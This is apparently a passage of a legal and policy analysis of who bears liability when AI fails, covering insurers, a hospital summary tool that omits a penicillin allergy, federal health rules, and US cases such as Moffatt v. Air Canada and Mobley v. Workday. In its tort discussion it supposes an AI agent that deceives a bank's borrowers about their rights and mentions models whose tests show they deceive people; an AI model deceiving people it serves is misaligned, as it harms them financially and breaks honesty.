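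An insurer can reduce its exposure by limiting the total it will pay for failures of any one model, or by selling cover to users of different models. Spreading cover across models works less well when most customers rely on a few providers. The insurer may also use the model that failed to handle claims, and would then have to process many claims at once without its usual tools. California has finalised rules that require insurers to assess how AI could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). A useful assessment would include both the models an insurer uses and those its customers use.

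### Whether insurers can price model safety

In principle, insurers could reward providers for safer models. If a provider cut the chance of failure from 4% to 2%, the premium for each bank in the example above would fall by about half a million dollars a year, whether or not the failures are correlated. That is a quarter of what each bank pays for the model, so the provider could charge more or win customers from its rivals.

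It is hard to tell which model is safer when each failure hits every customer at once. If failures were unrelated, an insurer with 500 customers would see about 20 a year with the worse model and 10 with the better one, so it could usually tell them apart within a year or two. If each failure hits all 500, the worse model fails about once in 25 years and the better one about once in 50. The chance of ten years without a failure is then 66% for the worse model and 82% for the better one, so an insurer would learn very little from a decade without one.

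Claims also take years to settle. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in 2019, patients sued in 2023, and a trial is unlikely before December 2027. An insurer that waited for final judgments might not learn how much a model's failures had cost until after the provider had retired the model.

The available data do not solve this problem. MIT and Gallagher Re found a 978% rise in generative AI lawsuits, but that figure measures cases filed, not money paid. The lawsuits also vary widely. Policyholder Pulse lists claims of discrimination by AI systems alongside claims that companies misled investors about their AI. An average across these cases would be of little use for estimating the risk of a bank's AI assistant.

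Insurers therefore have to rely mainly on tests. Unlike a single bank, they can test a model once for hundreds of customers and collect reports of small errors from all of them. But they cannot see how the provider trained the model or what the provider's own tests found. They can much more easily check whether a bank keeps logs and reviews risky answers, so they are likely to do more to improve their customers' checks than to make the models safer.

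Insurers could put more pressure on providers by refusing to cover models whose makers do not share test results or announce updates. A similar threat worked on the vendor that regulators nearly banned, but a foundation model provider has many customers who do not need AI insurance, and a rival insurer might require less disclosure.

An insurer would learn more about a model by selling the policy to its provider, which has the best evidence about the model and could share it in return for a lower premium. But a provider that has limited its liability to a year's fees needs little insurance against its customers' losses.

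## Hospitals and clinical AI

When a hospital uses AI in patient care, an error can injure a patient directly, whereas the UnitedHealth lawsuit concerns an insurer's refusal to pay for care. US law gives an injured patient possible claims against several parties, but suing the doctor and the hospital is usually easier than suing the companies that built the tool.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. Her record runs to 400 pages. A note from seven years ago records that penicillin gave her anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, but nobody added the allergy to the list that the hospital's prescribing software checks. The hospital summarises long records with a tool that an integrator built on another company's foundation model. The summary leaves out the allergy. A doctor reads the summary and prescribes a penicillin, the prescribing software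 gives no warning, and the patient suffers a cardiac arrest and permanent brain damage.

An omission like this is harder to notice than a false statement. An experienced doctor may notice a doubled dose, but a summary that omits an allergy looks like the summary of a patient who has none.

### The doctor

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Courts generally set that standard by what other specialists would have done. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. They explain that a patient whose doctor followed the software must show that doing so was unreasonable.

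*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) is similar to the allergy case. Doctors relied on a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as normal despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves.

The woman's lawyer would make the same argument and add that doctors ordinarily ask about allergies before prescribing. If she was too ill to answer, the doctor has a better defence. The dispute would then be whether a careful doctor would have searched 400 pages with other patients waiting. The answer may change as these tools spread, because most doctors could come to rely on summaries. Mello and Guha suggest that courts could one day see a failure to adopt such tools as harmful.

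2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes a randomised study of how jurors might judge a doctor who used AI, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. A team from Brown University asked 1,334 US adults, aged 18 to 89 and with English as their primary language, to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The researchers varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

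Participants were more likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had caught it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, including its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are wrong. A radiologist who overrules an AI looks less careless if half its alarms are false.

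The same team published a follow-up in 2026, in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleeding. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found fault if the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

The AI gave no alarm in the allergy case, so the closest comparison is a radiologist who agreed with an AI that also missed the abnormality. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants in the earlier study blamed that radiologist less. Real jurors might still be harsher on the doctor, because the allergy was in the patient's record. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second review reduces blame when the AI misses something, and the follow-up study cannot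 predict real verdicts.

An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults also suggested that following AI advice can protect doctors. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports the researchers' conclusion that doctors who accept AI advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. If doctors expect jurors to punish them more for rejecting AI advice than for following it, they have a reason to follow it even when they have doubts.

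### The hospital

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). If an employed doctor uses an AI tool negligently, the hospital may have to compensate the patient even if it made no mistakes in choosing or maintaining the tool. Many emergency doctors are contractors, but in many states a patient can still hold the hospital liable if it presented the doctor as its own.

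The hospital can also be negligent itself. Mello and Guha describe one case in which patients alleged that a hospital harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. In another, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error reprogramming an infusion pump, and the lawsuit named the doctors, a technician and the clinic. In the allergy case, the patient might show that the hospital kept using the tool after nurses reported missing allergies, or that it had never tested the tool on long records.

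Whether a claim is for malpractice or ordinary negligence also matters, because many states add requirements to malpractice suits, such as an expert's statement at the start, and some cap the damages. In the microscope case, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence. Lawyers could argue either way about a summary tool, because summarising a record is clerical work, but doctors use the summary to make medical decisions.

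Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports Mello's view that AI tools that keep a person in the loop may be more likely to make hospitals and clinicians liable, since the error may be connected to how the person used the tool. She also thinks that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by buying a less transparent tool, but it would then find it harder to prove its own claim against the supplier. Mello advises hospitals to record exactly which model version they use.

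### The integrator and the provider

Mello and Guha identify several obstacles for a patient who sues the integrator for a defective product. US courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is intangible, whereas the EU's revised directive expressly covers it. In one non-medical case, the court dismissed design defect claims partly because it did not consider algorithms to be products. Most states also require the patient to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. The patient has to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one.

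How hard that is depends on where the allergy was lost. If the integrator's code sent the model only the last five years of notes, the patient's expert could find that limit and propose a safer design, such as sending the whole record or warning the doctor that older notes are missing. A court accepted a similar theory in *Lowe v. Cerner*, upholding a claim that a confusing interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medication when they had not.

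The model may instead have received the old note and left it out. The expert would then have to explain why a network with billions of weights omitted one line, and describe a design that would have kept it, so the patient's claim is weakest when the fault lies in the foundation model itself.

The integrator's contract with the hospital can also weaken the patient's case. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the software developer, partly because its licence, though not binding on the patient, made doctors responsible for the final decision. The developer was also not a "healthcare provider" under state law. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so Mello and Guha expect results to vary with the contract and the state.

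The provider, the party furthest from the patient in the chain, had no contact with her or, if the integrator bought the model, with the hospital. It could argue that the integrator decided which notes to send and should have tested the result. If the provider was OpenAI, it could also cite its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A proposed federal immunity for developers whose tools professionals use would give it another defence.

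Courts have not settled these questions. Lawyers report that malpractice claims involving AI are starting to appear, but HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on developers' duties or on how to divide liability among the parties. No published US decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to address whether a foundation model provider must compensate a patient whose doctor relied on its model. Most malpractice claims settle, often confidentially, so the lack of decisions does not mean nobody has been hurt.

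### Three federal rules

State licensing authorities and Medicare, the largest US health insurance programme, already hold hospitals responsible for the quality of their care. Three sets of federal rules also apply to some clinical AI.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals and other bodies that receive federal health funding | Reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination through decision support tools | Apparently unaffected by a court ruling against other parts of the wider rule |
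| Transparency rule for health records | Developers of certified record software | Information about predictive tools, and management of their risks | Ends on 28 December |
| Medical device law | Makers of software that counts as a device | Compliance with the FDA's device requirements | Many decision support tools are exempt, and the FDA has eased enforcement for others |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health care. According to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the rule on decision support covers almost anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, even a paper triage flowchart. The hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

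The first task is trivial with a foundation model, because a patient's whole record usually includes age, sex and often race, so a tool that processes it almost always qualifies. The second is hard because the hospital cannot retrain the model and would have to compare errors across groups of patients to find a pattern. The rule also would not help the woman unless the omission was discriminatory, for example if the tool missed allergies more often in notes from appointments with an interpreter.

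In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that a federal court had struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity, but that core protections remained in effect. The affected provisions are void only to the extent that they extend sex discrimination to gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). Another federal office still relied on the non-discrimination rule in October, when it explained why it was repealing the transparency rule.

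The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health-record software. Since January 2025, this software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including the training data, known risks, test results and funding (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, removes this requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer have to manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification.

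ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It left the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the repeal, and that some said the information was mainly useful to hospital staff who buy and check software. Their argument is better, because a hospital committee deciding whether to buy a tool has time to read about its training data, even though a doctor treating pneumonia does not.

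The repeal might not have changed much in the woman's case. The rule applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so it would not have covered a summary tool the hospital bought separately. It was also unclear how well "predictive" described a tool that only summarises. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it, much as US banks have had to since April.

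The third set of rules concerns medical devices, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records
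- it supports a health professional's decisions
- it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for such a tool if a clinician reviews the draft and the tool does not analyse the image itself. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency did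 not ask for public comment first and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

The tool in the allergy case only summarises written notes, so it probably falls outside device regulation. Even if it had also recommended penicillin, the FDA might still not have regulated it as a device if the doctor could review the basis for the advice. A tool can support that review by linking each statement in its summary to a page of the record. But a fact missing from the summary has no link, so the doctor could check every link and still miss the allergy.

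Exemption from FDA review can help patients by leaving them free to sue. Mello and Guha explain that federal law blocks some state injury claims over devices that have passed this review. An integrator whose tool never went through it cannot use this defence.

The FDA may yet write rules for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how it should regulate them, according to *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026).

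### Pieces Technologies and its accuracy claims

Holding a vendor to its advertising may be easier than holding it to a general duty of care. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' conditions and drafted clinical notes. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to a 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General.

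The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law and found that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have deceived hospitals. The two sides settled in 2024, and Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, the settlement requires it to explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it.

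Pieces must also give customers documents on the data or models used in training, the product's intended use, its known limitations and the kinds of misuse that could harm patients, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. ONC is about to stop requiring similar information. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces could ask the state to end it after one. The company said that the state had misrepresented the agreement, and that it dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. The company also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations by severity.

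That lack of a common definition would matter in the allergy case, because a vendor that counts only false statements would leave an omitted allergy out of its hallucination rate. A hospital that knows the vendor's definition can ask for a separate figure on omissions.

Such a low rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. No hospital would do this before buying a tool, so hospitals have to rely on the vendor's figure or on their own smaller tests.

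The settlement made the vendor answer to a public authority, which is unusual in these supply chains. But the state acted against the company that sold the product and made the claims, not the maker of any underlying model, and the hospitals received no money. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the agreement as saying the products "are meant to be relied on by physicians and other medical staff". A hospital could use a statement like that against a vendor whose contract says doctors should not rely on the output. A hospital or an attorney general would have much less to use against a vendor that advertises no error rate.

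### What hospitals can negotiate

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use their contracts to have developers explain how they validated a model and how a hospital can audit it. Under the contract, the developer would pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital would pay for injuries that result from poor deployment or misuse. The contract could also require the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance, which matters if the integrator is a small company. Mello also advises hospitals to negotiate over disclaimers that shift liability to users.

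The suggested division works well when an injury has one cause, but the woman's injury had at least two. The tool omitted the allergy, and the doctor did not catch the omission. The integrator would call the doctor's failure misuse, especially if its terms told users to check every summary. A hospital should therefore ask for a clause stating that failing to notice an error in the output does not count as misuse. It should also ask for the indemnity to be exempt from the liability cap, which could otherwise limit it to a year's fees.

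In 2024 Mello thought hospitals had strong bargaining power because many vendors wanted their business and their patient data. This probably still applies to start-ups, but it is less convincing for electronic health record vendors, which already provide AI tools to most of the hospitals that use generative AI. A hospital will not replace its record system because it dislikes the liability clause for a summary tool. Even if a hospital gets every term it wants from an integrator, that contract gives it no claim against the model's provider.

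### The doctor as the last check

There are good reasons to make the doctor responsible for catching errors. The doctor is with the patient and can ask about allergies, which neither the integrator nor the provider can do. Doctors also notice things that are not in the record. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* describes a patient with early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whom an AI tool might clear to go home. An experienced emergency doctor may see that the patient does not look right.

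Human review can also change many outcomes when it is someone's job. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, though the AI may have been unable to decide some of those rather than wrong about them. The reviewers also knew which requests needed attention, whereas a doctor reading summaries does not know which one is missing an allergy.

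A doctor on a ward has much less time. If checking each summary against the record takes ten minutes, a doctor with 18 patients needs three hours a day to check them all. Hospitals buy these tools largely to save time, so checking every summary would remove most of the benefit.

People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which researchers call automation bias. Penn State mentions research in which AI prompted doctors to change their minds about treatment, which is dangerous when the AI is wrong. Automation bias can also outweigh improvements to a model. Suppose a tool's summaries omit a serious allergy 100 times a year and doctors catch 80 of the omissions, so 20 get through. The provider then improves the model, and omissions fall to 50. If doctors have come to trust the summaries and now catch only half of the omissions, 25 get through, five more than before the improvement.

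US policy is inconsistent about doctors' review of AI advice. The FDA's exemption depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a tool's advice, while ONC is abolishing its transparency rule partly because doctors rarely read such information. ONC's observation is a reason to doubt that doctors will use every opportunity to check, though it does not prove that they also ignore the patient's record.

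Doctors are better suited to a few specific checks than to verifying a whole summary. The hospital could require them to confirm allergies with the patient or a relative before the first dose of an antibiotic, which takes less than a minute. If nobody can answer, the tool could search the full record for words such as "anaphylaxis" and show the results beside the summary. That search would probably have prevented the woman's injury. The integrator is best placed to build the search, but after *Sampson* it may face little legal pressure to do so if its licence leaves the final decision to the doctor.

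## Whether an injured person can sue the provider in the United States

Someone harmed by an AI system usually sues the organisation they dealt with, because they know its name and it owes them legal duties. Suing the company that trained the model is much harder. US courts have let some claims against AI vendors and chatbot makers proceed, but none appears to have ordered a foundation model provider, in a published decision, to compensate the customer or patient of a bank, insurer or hospital.

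### The airline and its chatbot

The clearest case of a deployer being held responsible for its AI comes from Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the discount could not be claimed after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

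*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

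In an email to a discussion list, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected it to be the first of many like it. The decision does not bind any US court, but it shows why a customer's claim against the deployer is fairly simple. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a flight. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Moffatt did not need any to prove the claim. If Moffatt had sued an outside supplier of the chatbot instead, the duty would have been difficult to establish, because the supplier would have sold Moffatt nothing.

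### A vendor sued as its customers' agent

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, but not the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and none had hired him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

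Federal law bans discrimination by employers, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin reasoned that a company can be such an agent if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply criteria that employers had chosen, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to a machine differently from delegation to a person.

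She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool knowing that it screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor does not tell the employers, so they do not know about the discrimination and are not liable for intentional discrimination. Apparently nobody is liable unless the vendor is liable as the employers' agent.

Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true and asked only whether the law could give him a remedy. His claims of intentional discrimination failed even on that basis (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

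In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports Workday's objection that its tools could affect each employer's applicants differently, for example because a tool might train itself on that employer's workforce. Lin did not think this ruled out a group claim at that stage. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's response that the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

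On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. Workday also compares the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not, and points out that applicants to both reported rejection or silence. Most job applications end that way anyway, so the comparison would not reveal a moderate difference in rejection rates. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

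Chang distinguishes a vendor that takes part in a decision from one that only supplies a tool. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty, which would not make the spreadsheet's maker an agent. Chang argues that a vendor whose product only makes recommendations is still an agent if recruiters almost never override them. But a company that publishes a model's weights is not an agent of the employers that download them, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

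A provider that runs a model for its customers falls somewhere between Workday and the maker of a spreadsheet. Suppose a bank tells a rented model to rank loan applicants and rejects the bottom third without further review. The model evaluates the applicants, as Workday's software allegedly did, so a rejected applicant could argue that the bank had delegated the decision to the provider. The provider would reply that it sells a general tool, never agreed to assess borrowers, and did not help write the instructions that made the tool a screening system. The provider's argument seems stronger. If an integrator had built the screening product, the applicant would have a better claim against the integrator than against the provider. Lending also has its own discrimination rules, which cover anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, so an applicant might be able to sue the integrator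 without proving that it acted as the bank's agent.

Agency law normally requires the principal to control the agent, and a bank cannot control how a rented model reaches its answers. Chang thinks a business customer has enough control if it can override results, switch off features or end the contract. But a business can end its contract with almost any supplier, so this test would treat far too many suppliers as agents unless courts also require that the business handed over a real decision.

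### Other routes to the provider

Outside discrimination law, an injured person has to rely mainly on tort.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Main obstacle against a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The provider owed a duty, was careless, and so caused the harm | The duty rarely covers purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Courts have not settled whether software is a product |
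| Misrepresentation | The person reasonably relied on a false statement by someone who owed them a duty | The person usually dealt only with the bank or hospital |
| Agency under discrimination law | The deployer delegated a decision to the provider | A general-purpose model may count as a mere tool |

A duty of care is easiest to establish when someone is physically hurt. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, and it covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. The patient whose record summary omitted her penicillin allergy could therefore argue that the provider knew hospitals used its model on medical records. The provider would struggle to deny this if it sold a healthcare version of the model.

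The patient might also argue that the model is a defective product. Some courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision in which a Missouri appeals court did so for the Lyft ride-hailing app. A federal court in California has treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state court refused to treat the platforms themselves that way. Even if a model is a product, product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so it would not apply if a thief stole a model's weights or if a provider's own internal use of a model hurt an outsider.

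Causation is difficult to prove partly because the deployer and the integrator change the system. If the summary tool omitted the allergy, the provider can blame the integrator's instructions, the hospital's records or the doctor who did not ask. These arguments give the patient more to investigate, but they do not automatically defeat the claim, because an injury can have several legal causes and a doctor's failure to catch an error may itself be foreseeable.

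The other reason is that the patient must connect the injury to the provider's carelessness, not just to its model. Suppose the provider never tested the model on long medical records. The patient would have to show that testing would have revealed the omissions and that the provider would then have fixed the model, warned its customers or delayed its release. The provider holds most of the evidence about what it would have done.

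Moffatt's misrepresentation claim succeeded because the airline's chatbot spoke to the airline's own customer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, finding that the journalist had realised the answer was false within about an hour and a half. In Chang's interpretation, the user remained the decision-maker because the user chose the question and judged the answer. A bank customer who asks about a tax deadline is in a different position, because the customer has no reason to doubt the bank. But the bank presented the answer, so the natural defendant is the bank rather than the model's provider.

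### Why the law protects patients better than bank customers

The rule on pure economic loss affects a bank's customers far more than a hospital's patients. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), where a dry dock carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller and a company that had a contract with the boat's owner lost money. The court held that the company could not recover its loss from the dry dock. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court denied the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

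A physically injured person can recover the financial losses that follow from the injury. Suppose the patient who suffered brain damage needs $2 million of care and loses $1 million in earnings. If she proves her case against the provider, she can recover the full $3 million. The 40,000 savers who received the wrong deadline lost $500 each, or $20 million in total, but nobody was hurt. Even if they prove that the provider was careless and that its model caused the error, they will normally recover nothing from it in negligence. Product liability does not help them either, since it generally covers harm to people and property.

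The rule addresses courts' reasonable worry that a careless statement can spread to an unlimited number of people and create liability with no predictable limit. But it protects the provider even when, as here, the victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to calculate.

The savers can still sue the bank. They have accounts with it and relied on its assistant, much as Moffatt relied on the airline's, and the supervisor may also require the bank to compensate them. The economic loss rule therefore barely affects the bank's liability, but it leaves the bank almost no way to recover any of the cost from the provider except through their contract, which usually caps the provider's liability at a low amount. A hospital's provider, by contrast, has at least some reason to fear a direct claim.

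Discrimination law is an exception because it lets people sue over financial harm. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a biased model can seek compensation under the relevant statute even without a physical injury. This is partly why *Mobley* matters outside hiring. If courts accept that a vendor can be directly liable under such statutes, the economic loss rule will not protect it from those claims.

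An alignment failure can leave people with no claim against the provider, a gap Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". Suppose the AI agent in the earlier example misleads a bank's borrowers about their rights, and they pay money they do not owe. If a human employee had deliberately misled them, they could sue that employee for fraud. They cannot sue a model. The provider did not intend to deceive anyone, and it owes them no duty to take care against purely financial loss.

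### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should deal with such gaps by developing negligence law instead of replacing it. Foundation models do many jobs, while specialised forms of liability developed around narrower activities, such as selling goods or employing staff. Negligence applies wherever a developer fails to take reasonable care, including when it stores a model's weights insecurely or uses a dangerous model internally.

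A court deciding whether a provider was negligent can also weigh the benefits of its model against the harm. Under strict liability, the provider would pay for all the harm its model caused but would not collect all the benefits, many of which go to people who never pay it. It might then withhold a capability that does more good than harm.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. The first is a duty to take care against releasing AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Under this duty, the misled borrowers could recover their financial loss if the provider had failed to take reasonable care to prevent such behaviour. He finds some support in a 2023 New York case in which an investment bank's employee defrauded an outsider. The state's highest court allowed a claim that the bank had supervised the employee negligently, although the loss was purely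 financial. The bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A provider whose tests show that its model sometimes deceives people is in a similar position, and it also made the model.

His other proposal is a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could take the case to a jury without first producing expert evidence that the developer was careless. Jurors could infer carelessness from the behaviour itself, as they might if a piano fell out of a warehouse window. The injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

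These changes would help with alignment failures more than with plain mistakes. An agent that lies to borrowers does something that would be fraud if a human did it. The savers would probably still have no claim against the provider over the assistant's wrong deadline, because a mistake like that is not fraud. Ramakrishnan considers going further, using the example of a small business whose customer-service model mistakenly makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on. He doubts that contract or agency law would hold the business liable, and suggests that perhaps the developer should be. The *Moffatt* decision suggests that the customer may have a better claim against the business than he allows, at least for careless misstatements.

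Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability instead of negligence, mainly because it is hard to connect a particular careless act to the output of an opaque model. Ramakrishnan replies that US courts often relax the rules of proof when strict rules would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. One appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. On that approach, the patient could win without proving exactly what more testing would have changed. But courts differ in how much they relax the rules, and she would have to pay for years of litigation to find out whether she could win this way.

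Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin warned that negligence cases over self-driving cars would turn into expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan responds that courts do not need to understand a neural network any more than they need to understand a careless driver's brain. They can examine the developer's policies, its decision to release the product and its overall safety record. This works well for cars, which have crash rates, but less well for foundation models, because there may be no reliable figure for how often a given model omits drug allergies from summaries. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point when he rejects judging a model's "negligence" by its error rate.

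Catherine Sharkey is the best-known advocate of applying product liability to AI. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts might reasonably use it alongside negligence, but not as a substitute. This disagreement matters less than it seems for a patient whose hospital bought a finished tool, because many US product liability tests already resemble negligence and the patient would plead both.

Ramakrishnan's most serious reservation about tort liability of any form is that it can discourage developers from researching what a model might do, because a plaintiff may later use the findings against them. It can also reward riskier ways of releasing a model, since a provider that publishes the weights may leave no record that the model was involved in a harm, while one that runs the model on its own servers may have logs that prove it. He therefore concludes that governments urgently need to regulate the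 most advanced AI before harm occurs. A bank or hospital has a related reason to agree, because it needs the safety information that fear of lawsuits may discourage providers from producing.

### The suits against chatbot makers

Courts have been most willing to let injured people sue when the provider dealt directly with them. The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and held that the chatbot was a product under product liability law.

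The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother pursue Google on the theory that it had helped supply a component of the service, the underlying model. That part of the ruling is especially relevant to hospitals because it suggests that a court might hold a model's maker liable for harm done by another company's product. But it was an early ruling by a trial court, and no higher court will review it in this case because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related lawsuits.

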